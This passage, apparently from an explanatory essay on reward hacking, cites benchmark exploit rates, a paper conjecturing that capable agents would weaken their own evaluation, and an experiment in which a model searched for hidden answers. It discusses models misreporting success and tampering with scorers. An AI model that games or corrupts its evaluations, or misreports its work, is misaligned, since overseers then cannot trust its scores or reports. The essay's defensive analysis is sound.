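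Average rates are a reasonable basis for many decisions, because models trained on imperfect rewards do a great deal of useful work. In Thaman's benchmark, Opus 4.5 completed 88.5 percent of its tasks and used no exploits, while GPT-4o completed 79.5 percent and used exploits in 0.9 percent of runs. METR's central estimate is that Sol completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person about 11 hours, even when every detected cheat is scored as a failure. Treating every output as an attack would sacrifice most of this value. A company that reviews a random sample of a model's code can estimate how often the model misreports success and decide whether its work is worth the effort of checking.

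But random checks do little to protect anything the model can change, because one successful exploit could make all later scores meaningless. The scorer, its records and the hidden answers need protection against the best attack the model could find, even if the average model never attempts one. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* conjectured that sufficiently capable agents would weaken their own evaluation, and developers can take this precaution without accepting the threshold it predicted. The same worst-case standard applies to what a model can access during a test. In Gui's experiment, the searches found no answers because the answers were gone and the network was blocked, but on a programmer's own computer the same searches could have reached passwords and other people's projects.
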